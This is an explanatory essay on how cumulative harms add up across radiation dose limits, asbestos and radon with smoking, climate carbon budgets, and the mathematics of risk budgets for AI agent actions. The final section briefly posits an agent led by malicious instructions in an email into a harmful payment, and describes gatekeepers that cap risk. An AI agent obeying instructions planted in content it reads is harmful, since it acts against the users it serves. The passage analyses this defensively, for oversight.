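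Whether an annual dose limit protects the lens of the eye depends on whether the threshold for cataracts applies to each year's dose or to the cumulative dose. The ICRP puts the threshold at about 0.5 grays, for slow exposure as well as fast. The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommended cutting the limit for the lens from 150 to 50 millisieverts a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards the evidence as preliminary and points out that 150 is already less than half of the threshold. That comparison is reassuring only if the lens recovers between years. If damage accumulates, a worker exposed at the current limit reaches 500 millisieverts in three years and four months, or in ten years at the lower limit. Some research suggests that cataracts are a stochastic effect with no threshold, in which case neither limit would prevent them entirely.

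### Three positions on low doses

The ICRP and the National Research Council support the LNT model for radiation protection. The best evidence for it combines the two large cohorts with the track argument. The cohorts show harm down to total doses of about 50 to 150 milligrays, and at lower doses each track still does the same damage. Supporters can accept the model without believing that the line is exactly straight, as long as they think no other curve has better support.

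Others favour a practical threshold, a dose below which regulators should treat the risk as zero or ignore it. The Health Physics Society, an American professional body, advised in 2010 against calculating risks for doses below 50 millisieverts in a year or 100 in a lifetime. The French Academy report described earlier went further and proposed a true threshold. Perhaps the strongest human evidence for a threshold comes from Kerala, India, where some coastal sand is naturally radioactive. Nair and colleagues (2009) followed about 70,000 residents and found no increase in cancer with dose. For cancers other than leukaemia, the estimated slope was −0.13 per gray (95 percent interval −0.58 to 0.46). This is evidence against a steep slope at low dose rates, but the interval overlaps with that of INWORKS, so a slope of 0.3 or 0.4 would be consistent with both studies.

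The third position is hormesis, the idea that low doses are beneficial. In 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received three petitions to abandon the LNT model, largely on this ground. The petitioners wanted to raise the workers' limit from 50 to 100 millisieverts a year, give the public the same limit, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. Laboratory support for hormesis comes mainly from the adaptive response, which is brief. The most striking human claim comes from W. L. Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2004 that cancer mortality among residents of Taiwanese apartments built with radioactive steel was only 3 percent of the national rate. They had not adjusted for age, and the residents were young. Hwang and colleagues (2006), who adjusted for age and sex, found a much smaller deficit of cancer overall and an excess of leukaemia among men. The commission denied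 the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no major scientific body that endorsed it as a basis for regulation.

The case for hormesis is the weakest of the three. The choice between the other two positions depends largely on where the threshold is set. A practical threshold of 100 milligrays over a lifetime is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, but a threshold of 10 milligrays is compatible with all of these cohorts.

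### The American proposal to drop ALARA

In July 2026, under an executive order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reconsidered the LNT model and ALARA, the rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. It found that scientists do not agree on a threshold for cancer and that no alternative model is ready for use. According to a 2020 analysis it cites, any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what the United States allows a worker in one year. The commission therefore proposes to keep the linear model as a "partial basis" for its rules but give less weight to the claim that there is no threshold.

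The commission proposes replacing ALARA with a graded approach. As a worker's dose passes set levels, the employer must take stricter measures to keep it below the limit. The commission says that ALARA has no clear stopping point and that inspectors can enforce it inconsistently. It adds that many companies spend far more on avoiding a unit of dose than is worthwhile under the commission's own guidance.

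The amount in that guidance is proportional to dose. According to the American Institute of Physics, the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A person-rem is 10 millisieverts to one person, or 1 millisievert to each of ten people. At the commonly used risk of death of about 5 percent per sievert, this comes to roughly $10 million for each death avoided. Applying one price to every rem below the limit makes sense only if every rem does the same harm, as the LNT model assumes. The model can therefore supply the stopping point that the commission finds missing, and a company could apply the same test under ALARA.

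The effect on safety depends on what employers do when the law no longer requires them to reduce doses below the limit. The average exposed worker in INWORKS accumulated about 21 milligrays, which the American limit would allow in five months. A worker who received 20 millisieverts every year for 40 years would accumulate 800 millisieverts. At the rate of increase estimated in INWORKS, that would raise the death rate from solid cancer by 42 percent, in a country where about 20 percent of people would die of such cancers anyway. Most of workers' protection in practice therefore comes from keeping doses far below the limit.

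The commission expects little to change. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that current operators could keep their programmes, although the proposal would raise the dose limits for radioactive releases. The commission's chairman told McDermott that he foresaw no major changes at existing large reactors, but that developers of smaller ones could move faster. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. The commission's draft analysis estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. That is small compared with the large economic costs the commission attributes to ALARA, so either the rule will change little or the analysis omits most of the benefit.

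Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

### Smoking with asbestos

A radiation dose budget adds up one kind of harm. Cohorts of smokers show what can happen when a second cause of the same cancer is present. Epidemiologists compare the joint effect of two exposures with two predictions, using rate ratios (a group's death rate divided by the rate among people with neither exposure). If A and B are the ratios for each exposure alone, the joint ratio is A + B − 1 when the extra deaths add, and A × B when each exposure multiplies the risk by the same factor with or without the other.

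Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) compared American and Canadian insulation workers, who had handled asbestos for years, with men who had not. Each year, lung cancer killed 11.3 of every 100,000 men who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 58.4 of those exposed only to asbestos, 122.6 of those who only smoked and 601.6 of those with both exposures. If the two risks were additive, the rate for men with both would have been about 170 per 100,000. Asbestos added 47 deaths per 100,000 among non-smokers and 479 among smokers, about ten times as many.

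Markowitz and colleagues (2013) followed 2,377 insulation workers and 54,243 other manual workers. They separated the insulation workers who had asbestosis (lung scarring caused by asbestos) from those who did not.

| Asbestos group | Asbestos alone | Smoking alone | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insulators (Hammond and colleagues) | 5.2 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 53.2 |
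| Without asbestosis (Markowitz and colleagues) | 3.6 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 14.4 |
| With asbestosis (Markowitz and colleagues) | 7.4 | 10.3 | 16.7 | 76.2 | 36.8 |

In the older data, the joint effect of asbestos and smoking is almost exactly multiplicative. In the newer data, it is close to additive in men without asbestosis and about a third of the way from additive to multiplicative in men with it. Lungs scarred by asbestosis may be more vulnerable to smoke, or asbestosis may mark the men who inhaled the most fibres. If the first explanation is right, the synergy depends on whether a man develops asbestosis, which a count of fibres and cigarettes would not show.

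The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Non-smokers rarely die of lung cancer, so estimates for asbestos alone rest on few deaths. For insulators without asbestosis, the 95 percent interval for asbestos alone is 1.7 to 7.6. If the true ratio were 1.7, multiplying the separate ratios for asbestos and smoking would give a joint ratio of 17.5, which is within the interval around the observed 14.4 (10.7 to 19.4).

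Where the risks multiply, no fixed conversion rate between asbestos fibres and cigarettes can give the correct combined risk. If each unit of either exposure alone adds 1 to the rate ratio, four units of one give a ratio of 5, but two units of each, also four in total, give 3 × 3 = 9. A regulator can protect smokers by setting the asbestos limit at a level that is safe for them, but this makes the limit stricter for everyone else.

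The risk from smoking also depends on how long ago a person quit. Markowitz and colleagues found that lung cancer mortality among insulators who quit smoking halved within ten years. A lifetime total of cigarettes can't fall, so a budget based on it would treat a man who quit 20 years ago the same as one who smoked the same number and quit yesterday.

### Smoking with radon

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into mines and houses. Darby and colleagues (2005) pooled 13 European case-control studies, which compared the past radon exposure of 7,148 people with lung cancer and 14,208 people without it. Each additional 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air raised the risk of lung cancer by about 16 percent, and this percentage did not differ significantly between smokers and non-smokers.

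The same percentage increase in risk means far more deaths among smokers than among non-smokers. Darby and colleagues estimated that a lifelong non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by age 75 rises from 0.4 percent with no radon to 0.7 percent at 400 becquerels per cubic metre. A smoker's risk rises from 10 to 16 percent, but would reach only 10.3 percent if the two risks were additive. Darby and colleagues applied the same increase, 16 percent per 100 becquerels per cubic metre, to both groups, so these estimates illustrate how the risks would multiply but don't test whether they do.

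The National Research Council's 1999 review of 11 groups of miners, who had much higher exposures, found that radon and smoking together did more harm than an additive model predicts but less than a multiplicative one predicts.

The miners' risk also varied with the rate of exposure, not just the total. For the same cumulative exposure, those exposed slowly over many years had more lung cancer than those exposed quickly, the reverse of what the linear-quadratic model predicts for X-rays. Radon's decay products give off alpha particles, and one possible explanation is that a cell crossed by several of them is little more likely to become cancerous than a cell crossed by one, so some of the particles in a rapid exposure add little risk. In most houses the exposure is so low that few cells receive more than one particle, and the National Research Council expected the effect of rate to disappear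 there.

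## Climate simulations that emit the same carbon along different paths

Earth's carbon emissions have followed only one path, so climate researchers can't compare real cases the way epidemiologists compare people who received the same radiation dose in an instant or over thirty years. They test path-independence mainly with Earth system models, which simulate the air, oceans and land and track how carbon moves between them. They start several copies of a model from the same preindustrial state and add the same total carbon to each on a different schedule. If warming depends only on the total, every copy should be equally warm once it has received all its carbon. Temperatures vary by chance from year to year, so researchers average over several years and often repeat each run.

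### What the historical record can add

The Earth has warmed roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions, but this is weak evidence for path-independence, because emissions grew more or less exponentially for most of the industrial era. Under exponential growth, warming can rise in proportion to total emissions even if it depends on their timing. For example, if emissions of a gas with an atmospheric lifetime of 10 years grow by 2 percent a year, the amount in the air is always a sixth of everything ever emitted. If emissions then stop growing, the amount in the air soon levels off while the total keeps rising.

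Winkler, Myneni and colleagues (2024) argue in *Carbon system state determines warming potential of emissions* that much climate modelling has the same weakness. The standard experiment raises the carbon dioxide concentration by 1 percent a year, which is also exponential growth.

The record also includes warming from methane and cooling from air pollution. Both affect the effective TCRE, which researchers calculate by dividing observed warming by cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues (2025), in *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop*, note that the effective TCRE changes with the mix of emissions. The TCRE itself depends much less on the scenario, but nobody can observe it directly.

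Measurements are more useful for checking separate parts of the models, such as the share of emissions that stays in the air. According to *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, people emitted 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025, and the air gained 4.4 billion. It had gained 8.0 billion the year before, when an El Niño led the land to absorb less carbon. Swings of this size make it hard to detect a gradual change in the land and ocean sinks, the kind of change that could make the emissions path matter.

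### The warming from one year of emissions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of the TCRE of 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Its "likely" range, which has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value, is 1.0 to 2.3 °C. A tonne of carbon forms about 3.66 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the best estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

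The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects total carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. Emissions at that rate would therefore warm the planet by about 0.02 °C a year (likely range 0.012 to 0.027 °C), or about 1 °C over fifty years.

The TCRE's range extends about 40 percent below and above the best estimate. If a change in the emissions schedule alters warming by 5 or 10 percent, ignoring the schedule adds much less error to a carbon budget than the uncertainty in the TCRE does.

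### Twenty-four schedules against four

Herrington and Zickfeld (2014), in *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response over a broad range*, ran 24 emission schedules through a climate model of intermediate complexity, which simplifies the physics to make long runs practical. The schedules were grouped by total emissions into five groups, from 1,275 to 5,275 billion tonnes of carbon, and emission rates varied within each group. In the century or so after emissions stopped, the climate was approximately the same for every schedule with the same total.

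Proportionality held over a narrower range. Warming per tonne was constant up to about 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon and declined beyond that, which fits Seshadri's argument that path-independence has a firmer basis than proportionality. At the IPCC's best estimate, 1,500 billion tonnes would cause about 2.5 °C of warming, so the proportional range includes the limits governments have discussed most, 1.5 and 2 °C.

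Winkler and colleagues found a larger effect of path. They used a single, more detailed model, in which forests can spread and die back, and simulated emissions of 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon on four schedules. They spread each schedule over either 100 or 200 years and ran each combination three times.

| Schedule | Share emitted in the first half | Warming, 100-year schedule | Warming, 200-year schedule |
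|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 1.85 °C | 1.78 °C |
| Falling steadily to zero | 75% | 1.89 °C | 1.63 °C |
| Rising, then falling | 50% | 1.94 °C | 1.72 °C |
| Rising exponentially | 20% | 1.86 °C | 1.82 °C |

The reported difference of about 0.31 °C for the same total emissions is between the warmest 100-year run and the coolest 200-year run, so it combines the effect of the schedule's shape with that of doubling its length. Among the 100-year schedules, the largest difference is 0.09 °C, which is no more than the chance variation between repeated runs of some schedules. Among the 200-year schedules, it is 0.19 °C, or about 11 percent of the average warming, which is harder to attribute to chance.

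Forests explain much of the difference. Trees take decades or centuries to spread into land that a warmer, carbon-rich atmosphere has made suitable for them. When most emissions come early, forests have time to respond before the schedule ends. In the 200-year runs, the falling schedule ended with about 100 billion tonnes more stored carbon and up to 4 million square kilometres more tree cover than the exponential one. On the falling schedule, 30 percent of the emitted carbon was still in the air at the end, compared with 47 percent on the exponential schedule.

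The exponential schedule left 57 percent more added carbon in the air but caused only 12 percent more warming. The difference in warming is smaller mainly because of the ocean. After early emissions, the ocean has already taken up a lot of heat and absorbs less of the energy that the remaining gas traps, so more of that energy warms the surface. Warming in this model is roughly path-independent because two large effects of emitting early, less carbon left in the air and more surface warming from what is left, nearly cancel.

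Timing and wording explain part of the disagreement with Herrington and Zickfeld. They looked at the climate after emissions had stopped, while the table gives temperatures at the moment the last carbon was emitted. Winkler and colleagues also found that their paths converged, but slowly, with differences of up to 0.2 °C remaining a century later. A difference of a tenth could also count as "approximately independent". Winkler and colleagues further argue that earlier tests used simplified models or left out slow changes in vegetation, and a model without those changes would miss part of the effect.

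The two studies also find opposite effects of emitting carbon faster. In Herrington and Zickfeld's model, faster emissions cause less warming per tonne, whereas in Winkler and colleagues' model, all four schedules cause more warming when they take 100 years instead of 200. Faster emissions leave the oceans less time to warm, which lowers the final temperature, but they also leave forests and oceans less time to absorb carbon, which raises it. The models probably differ in which of these effects is stronger.

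The IPCC's range for the TCRE is 1.3 °C wide per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Winkler and colleagues suggest that path effects could widen it to 1.55 °C, a figure they get by adding their own range of 0.25 °C. If the two uncertainties are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 1.32 °C. The path would then add little to the uncertainty in warming, even if its effect on forests is real.

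### Constant, zero and negative emissions

A result from one model may reflect that model's peculiarities. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, compared nine Earth system models and one model of intermediate complexity on identical emissions schedules. They also used three much simpler climate models, with about 1,000 versions of each to represent uncertainty about the climate.

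In the main schedule, emissions stay at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, close to the present rate, for a century. The total is then 1,000 billion tonnes, so the warming at that point gives the TCRE directly. In one continuation emissions stop immediately, and in the other they decline until they are negative, representing people removing more carbon dioxide than they emit.

| Years | Annual emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) | Running total at the end (billion tonnes of carbon) |
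|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 101–150 | Falling from 10 to 0 | 1,250 |
| 151–200 | Falling from 0 to −10 | 1,000 |
| 201–300 | −10 | 0 |

After the first century, warming in the Earth system models ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 °C. Each model's results stayed close to a straight line, but the slopes differed greatly between models. The land stopped absorbing extra carbon in some models and continued to absorb it in others.

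The older experiment, in which the concentration rises by 1 percent a year, reaches the same total by another path. Its emissions grow from about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year to between 16 and 22 billion, and add up to 1,000 billion in about 65 years. On average, this faster path produced 0.12 °C more warming at that total, but the average difference had shrunk to 0.05 °C about a century after emissions stopped. This is decent evidence that the total predicts the eventual temperature better than it predicts the temperature on the way there.

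The zero emissions commitment is the change in temperature after carbon dioxide emissions stop. In the flat10MIP runs, temperatures stayed roughly stable while the carbon dioxide concentration fell. Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, explain this by fitting a simple model to the ten larger models. Fifty years after emissions stop, the ocean's slow response has added about 0.22 °C of warming on average, while the land and sea have removed enough carbon dioxide to cool the surface by about 0.23 °C.

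The average temperature change across the ten models is close to zero, but individual results span about 0.6 °C. Eight models cool slightly and two continue to warm. Differences in the ocean's heat response account for more of this spread than differences in the carbon cycle. A cumulative budget with no allowance for later warming therefore matches the model average but could be wrong for the real Earth.

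When emissions turned negative, the models departed further from the rule. In most models the temperature peaked before emissions reached zero, and in others it peaked afterwards. At a given cumulative total, the temperature could be higher or lower when the total was falling than when it was rising, typically by about 10 percent of the TCRE. By year 300, when as much carbon had been removed as emitted, the simulated climates ranged from 0.7 °C cooler than preindustrial to 0.5 °C warmer.

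Bringing total emissions back to zero does not restore the original climate because the carbon ends up in different places. In year 300 the oceans still held 120 to 220 billion tonnes more carbon than at the start, while the land had gained nothing or lost up to 50 billion. The air must therefore have held less carbon than before industrialisation. In some models the surface was still warmer than at the start because the ocean had not yet released all its extra heat.

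Two of the three simple models cooled more under negative emissions than any Earth system model did. These simple models helped produce the IPCC's latest assessment of emission scenarios, so plans that rely on them may overestimate how easily carbon removal can reverse warming. The 2026 decomposition also relies on a simple model, which stops tracking carbon dioxide accurately within about 50 years after emissions depart from the constant rate used to fit it.

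The World Climate Research Programme is preparing a new assessment of these quantities for the next IPCC report. At its April 2025 workshop, participants defined the TCRE as the response of global temperature to carbon dioxide emissions alone. They recommended measuring it at or near 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, but did not tie the definition to one experiment. They agreed to assess warming after emissions reach zero separately. Jones and colleagues report that this later warming varies with time and with how warm the planet already is, so it isn't a fixed property of the Earth. They also found less evidence on negative emissions than on positive or zero emissions. The workshop did not produce a new value for the TCRE, so the IPCC's 1.65 °C remained the reference.

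### Gases whose rate matters more than their sum

Methane stays in the air for only about a decade, so its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. If methane emissions fall by half, its concentration eventually falls too, whereas halving carbon dioxide emissions only slows the rise in temperature.

National inventories hide this difference when they convert methane into "carbon dioxide equivalent", usually by comparing the warming effects of the two gases over 100 years. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts methane emissions in 2024 at 9.3 billion tonnes on this scale. A century at that rate adds up to 930 billion tonnes, and multiplying by the TCRE predicts 0.42 °C of further warming. But constant methane emissions cause most of their warming within the first few decades and add to it slowly after that. The annual figure may be useful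 for comparing gases, but adding it up over a century does not predict warming correctly.

Sulphur dioxide cools the climate by forming particles that reflect sunlight, but these last only days or weeks. Cutting this pollution is good for people's lungs, but it removes the cooling almost immediately and exposes warming that greenhouse gases had already caused.

A carbon budget alone therefore cannot guarantee a temperature limit. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) argues that countries need stringent methane cuts as well as net-zero carbon dioxide emissions to keep peak warming well below 2 °C. This requires separate policies to limit total carbon dioxide emissions and the rate of methane emissions.

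### Feedbacks and slow responses

Warming also causes emissions that no budget holder has authorised. When permafrost thaws, microbes turn some of its carbon into carbon dioxide and methane. Methane emissions from wetlands have already risen. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Forster and colleagues, found that natural wetlands released 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, mainly because of rising temperatures.

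A feedback that released the same extra carbon for every tenth of a degree of warming, without much delay, would raise the TCRE only slightly. Total emissions would fail as a predictor of warming if a large release began only above some temperature, or continued for centuries after warming had stopped. In either case, this year's emissions could have effects that the current ratio of warming to emissions does not capture.

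Some parts of the climate depend on the path even if the temperature does not. Seawater expands as it absorbs heat, so sea level depends on how long the surface has been warm as well as how warm it is. Suppose one planet warms steadily to 1.5 °C over a century, while another reaches 1.5 °C at the start and stays there. If the ocean gains heat at a rate proportional to surface warming, the second planet's seawater will have expanded twice as much after 100 years, because its average warming was twice as high.

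Winkler and colleagues' runs show a similar trade-off. Earlier emissions led to less surface warming at the end of the schedule and less sea-ice loss, but could cause more sea-level rise, so no single ranking of the schedules holds for all three harms.

Herrington and Zickfeld found that Arctic sea ice declined roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions. However, the peak response of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, depended strongly on the emission rate. A carbon budget may therefore be much less useful for predicting changes in ocean currents than for predicting sea ice loss.

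### From added warming to added damage

Two equal emissions of carbon dioxide can cause the same warming but different amounts of damage. If damage rises with the square of warming, a further 0.02 °C does nearly three times as much damage at 1.4 °C of warming as at 0.5 °C. If an ice sheet or a coral reef has a temperature threshold, emissions may do it little harm for decades and then cause a large loss with a little more warming.

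Measurements show that marine heatwaves have increased proportionally faster than global warming. Forster and colleagues count the days on which the sea surface is hotter than on 99 percent of comparable days in 1985–2014. The global average rose about 60 percent, from 36 days a year in 2007–2016 to 58 in 2016–2025, while global warming increased by only about a quarter. The count is probably closer to the harm than average temperature is, though it doesn't measure damage directly, because heat above a fixed limit kills many marine organisms.

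A cap on emissions can still limit damage of this kind if the damage depends only on peak temperature, although researchers may not know the threshold precisely enough to set the cap. If the duration or rate of warming also matters, even an accurate peak temperature is not enough to predict the damage. An ice sheet might survive a few decades above its threshold but not several centuries. A forest might adapt to 2 °C of warming over 300 years but not over 100. Removing carbon later could lower the temperature but would not bring back a species that had already died out.

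### The remaining budget for 1.5 °C

Carbon budgets have separate terms for other gases, feedbacks and delayed warming. To calculate the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues subtract the warming that other factors will cause from the warming left before that limit, then convert the rest into an amount of carbon dioxide.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.50 °C |
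| Human-caused warming, 2016–2025 average | −1.24 °C |
| Expected further warming from other gases and particles | −0.10 °C |
| Warming after emissions reach zero | 0 °C |
| Warming left for carbon dioxide | 0.16 °C |
| Divided by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes | About 360 billion tonnes |
| Emissions from the middle of the decade to the end of 2025 | −213 billion tonnes |
| Allowance for permafrost and similar feedbacks | −7 billion tonnes |
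| Published remaining budget from January 2026 | 130 billion tonnes |

(The rounded figures in the table give about 136 billion tonnes, so the published result presumably uses more precise inputs.)

At the central TCRE, 130 billion tonnes would cause only about 0.06 °C of warming. The budget is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in the other terms can exceed it. A change of 0.1 °C in the allowance for other gases moves the budget by about 220 billion tonnes. The value of zero used for delayed warming could also be wrong by more than 0.1 °C, given the spread between models.

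Forster and colleagues assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. The carbon budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how well countries control emissions other than carbon dioxide. If the methane cuts fail, there may be no carbon budget left for limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The allowance of 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks equals only about two months of current emissions. It may be a reasonable median estimate for such a small amount of further warming, but it leaves little margin for an abrupt release.

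Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes, less than one year of emissions, for an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Both probabilities account only for uncertainty in the TCRE. When Forster and colleagues also include uncertainty in delayed warming, other gases and feedbacks, the budget for a high chance of meeting a low temperature limit becomes negative.

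In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions. Even if this budget starts a year later than the one in the table, the two estimates differ by less than 0.03 °C of warming. The difference looks large in tonnes because little of the budget is left.

Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5 °C around 2030. If emissions exceed the budget, returning to 1.5 °C would require removing carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues consider it likely that, for a small excess, removing a tonne roughly cancels the warming from emitting one. They warn that this assumption is less reliable for a large excess, and the wide range of temperatures at the end of the flat10MIP runs supports their caution.

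## The mathematics of adding up AI risk

Nobody has measured how harm rises with the number of actions an AI agent takes, but some rules for adding risks can be proved mathematically. The risk figures themselves still have to come from data.

### Expected losses

An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, with each one weighted by its probability. *CENTRY* defines the risk of an AI system this way, as the expected size of the harm over a given period. If the total harm X is the sum of the harms from n actions, then

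E[X] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ],

where E stands for the expected value. This holds whether or not the harms depend on one another. Suppose an agent makes two payments, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $100. The expected loss is $1 per payment and $2 for the pair. If the failures are independent, the agent occasionally loses $100 and very rarely $200. If the payments always fail together, it loses $200 one time in a hundred. The average is $2 either way.

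The formula applies only if total harm is a sum. When two actions leak the same customer list, the second leak does little further harm, so adding the expected losses overstates the total. When two leaks together reveal something that neither reveals alone, adding understates it. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use the largest loss instead of the sum to assess the safety of a chain of agents. In one of their examples, a drone flies through two rooms, and its loss depends on how close it comes to an obstacle. Keeping well clear in one room does not make up for a near miss in the other. They consider a sum the natural choice when the losses are costs.

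An average also hides how widely losses vary, which matters to an insurer. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, charges each action a toll for the risk it adds compared with a safer default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. Chen's standard measure of risk gives extra weight to large losses:

risk = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γX)],

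where a higher γ means a stronger aversion to large losses. With γ = 0.01 per dollar, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 counts as $1.70. Two such payments count as $3.41 if they are independent, which is twice the single figure before rounding. If they always fail together, they count as $6.19. The second payment then adds $4.49, so a correct charge for it has to take the first payment into account.

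### The chance of at least one failure

The union bound is the theorem that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. By the rule for expected losses, the expected number of failures equals that sum, even when the failures depend on each other. Whenever anything fails, the number of failures is at least one, so the chance of at least one failure cannot be higher than the expected number.

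Take the gatekeeper that approves 1,000 actions in a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious harm.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | Expected number | Average number on a day with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same day | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.995% | 0.01 | 1.005 |
| All together or not at all | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1,000 |

If the separate estimates are right, the operator's 1 percent is therefore a valid ceiling in every case. It is almost exact when failures are independent and a thousand times too high when all the actions fail together. In that last case, a day with any failure is also a thousand times worse, so the ceiling is loosest where a failure would do the most damage. Experiments are needed to find out which row comes closest to real agents.

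If failures are independent and each of T actions has the same chance h of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − h)^T. This grows less than proportionally with T, because an action can cause the first failure only if no earlier action has failed. With h at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63 percent after 100,000 actions and 86 percent after 200,000, while the simple sum, known as the union bound, is 100 and 200 percent. Those sums are correct upper limits but uninformative. The union bound works best for small totals, such as a budget of 1 percent.

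Shabadi and Alur use the bound to divide a risk budget among agents that work in sequence. They look for a level of loss that the whole chain exceeds at most 10 percent of the time. Their algorithm gives each agent a share of the 10 percent, finds the loss that the agent exceeds no more often than its share allows, and takes the highest of these losses. In one chain, eight agents moved through a series of simulated rooms, and their shares ranged from 0 to 2.3 percent.

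With independent losses, plenty of samples and a fine enough division of the budget, the resulting level covers between 90 and 90.5 percent of runs, so the bound is close to exact. In the researchers' simulations, coverage settled at around 91 percent. When they artificially correlated the losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but broke down at complete correlation, where the method becomes too cautious, not unsafe. If eight agents always have identical losses, splitting the 10 percent budget equally gives each 1.25 percent, so the chain exceeds the calculated level only 1.25 percent of the time.

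### When one action changes the risk of the next

Agents choose later actions in response to earlier results, so the risk of an action can depend on what came before. Suppose an agent reads an email and then makes a payment. One email in 1,000 contains malicious instructions. The payment goes wrong 1 time in 100,000 after an ordinary email, but half the time after a malicious one. The payment's average risk of going wrong is about 1 in 2,000, or about 50 times the figure that a test with only ordinary emails would give.

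The conditional risk of an action is its risk given everything that has already happened. Assigning every payment a risk of 1 in 2,000 would be right on average but would not help the gatekeeper stop the dangerous one. A gatekeeper that recognised the malicious email should assign a 50 percent risk to the payment that follows, and a 1 percent risk budget would then block it.

A running total of conditional charges gives a valid bound even though the agent keeps adapting. Each charge must be at least the chance that the action fails, given everything the gatekeeper knows when it decides, including the agent's chosen action. The gatekeeper refuses any action that would take the total above a budget B. The expected number of failures among approved actions is then at most the expected total of their charges, which is at most B. By the same reasoning as before, the chance of at least one failure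 is also at most B. The bound may not hold if charges are too low, but overestimating them only makes it more cautious.

In the companion paper on insuring actions, Chen applies this to financial reserves. Each approved action has a reserve large enough that, given the history so far, there is only a small chance that the action's loss exceeds it. If these chances add up to at most 5 percent over a run, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the agent's total loss never exceeds its total reserves. Splitting the 5 percent equally over 1,000 actions allows each reserve a 1-in-20,000 chance of being too small.

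*CENTRY* uses the same argument to keep the risks from datasets, hardware and models below their limits at every step. An overall failure chance of 5 percent over 100 steps allows each of the three components a 1 in 6,000 chance of exceeding its limit at each step, and the error in the estimated probability has to be smaller than that. The theorem is correct, but its conditions would be very hard to check. Confirming a chance below 1 in 6,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 18,000 independent trials without a violation, and nobody can count the violations directly because the component risks are hidden.

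Conditional risks are harder to estimate than averages because each particular history is rare. Chen raises a further problem with conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past errors to set an upper limit on new ones. The standard version requires new actions to resemble the sample, but they generally don't when the agent's choices respond to the charges. The gatekeeper therefore needs a method that keeps adjusting to the agent's behaviour.

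### Charging for marginal harm

When harm accelerates as exposure builds up, pricing each action as if it were the only one gives too low a total. Chen avoids this by keeping a running total of exposure, E, and a function Φ(E) for the risk that goes with it, where Φ(0) = 0. An action that adds exposure e pays only for the increase:

charge = Φ(E + e) − Φ(E).

Over a series of actions that takes the running total from 0 to E₁, E₂ and eventually Eₙ, the charges are

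[Φ(E₁) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)] = Φ(Eₙ).

The middle terms cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last term.

Suppose harm equals the square of total exposure, and each action is charged for the harm it adds. Ten actions of one unit each are charged 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, for a total of 100, which is the harm from ten units. A single action of ten units is also charged 100, and two actions of five units are charged 25 and 75. Chen calls this the no-splitting theorem, because dividing the same exposure into smaller actions leaves the total charge unchanged. If each action were instead charged as if it were the only one, the ten one-unit actions would be charged only 10 in total. The individual charges still depend on the order, so the tenth unit is charged 19 times as much as the first.

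The cancellation is arithmetic and works for any function Φ. For the total to match the real risk, Chen must also assume that the agent's earlier actions affect future losses only through accumulated exposure. Future losses also depend on outside conditions, which are described separately. The theorem covers only the actions that a contract counts together, such as those of one company in one currency over a set period.

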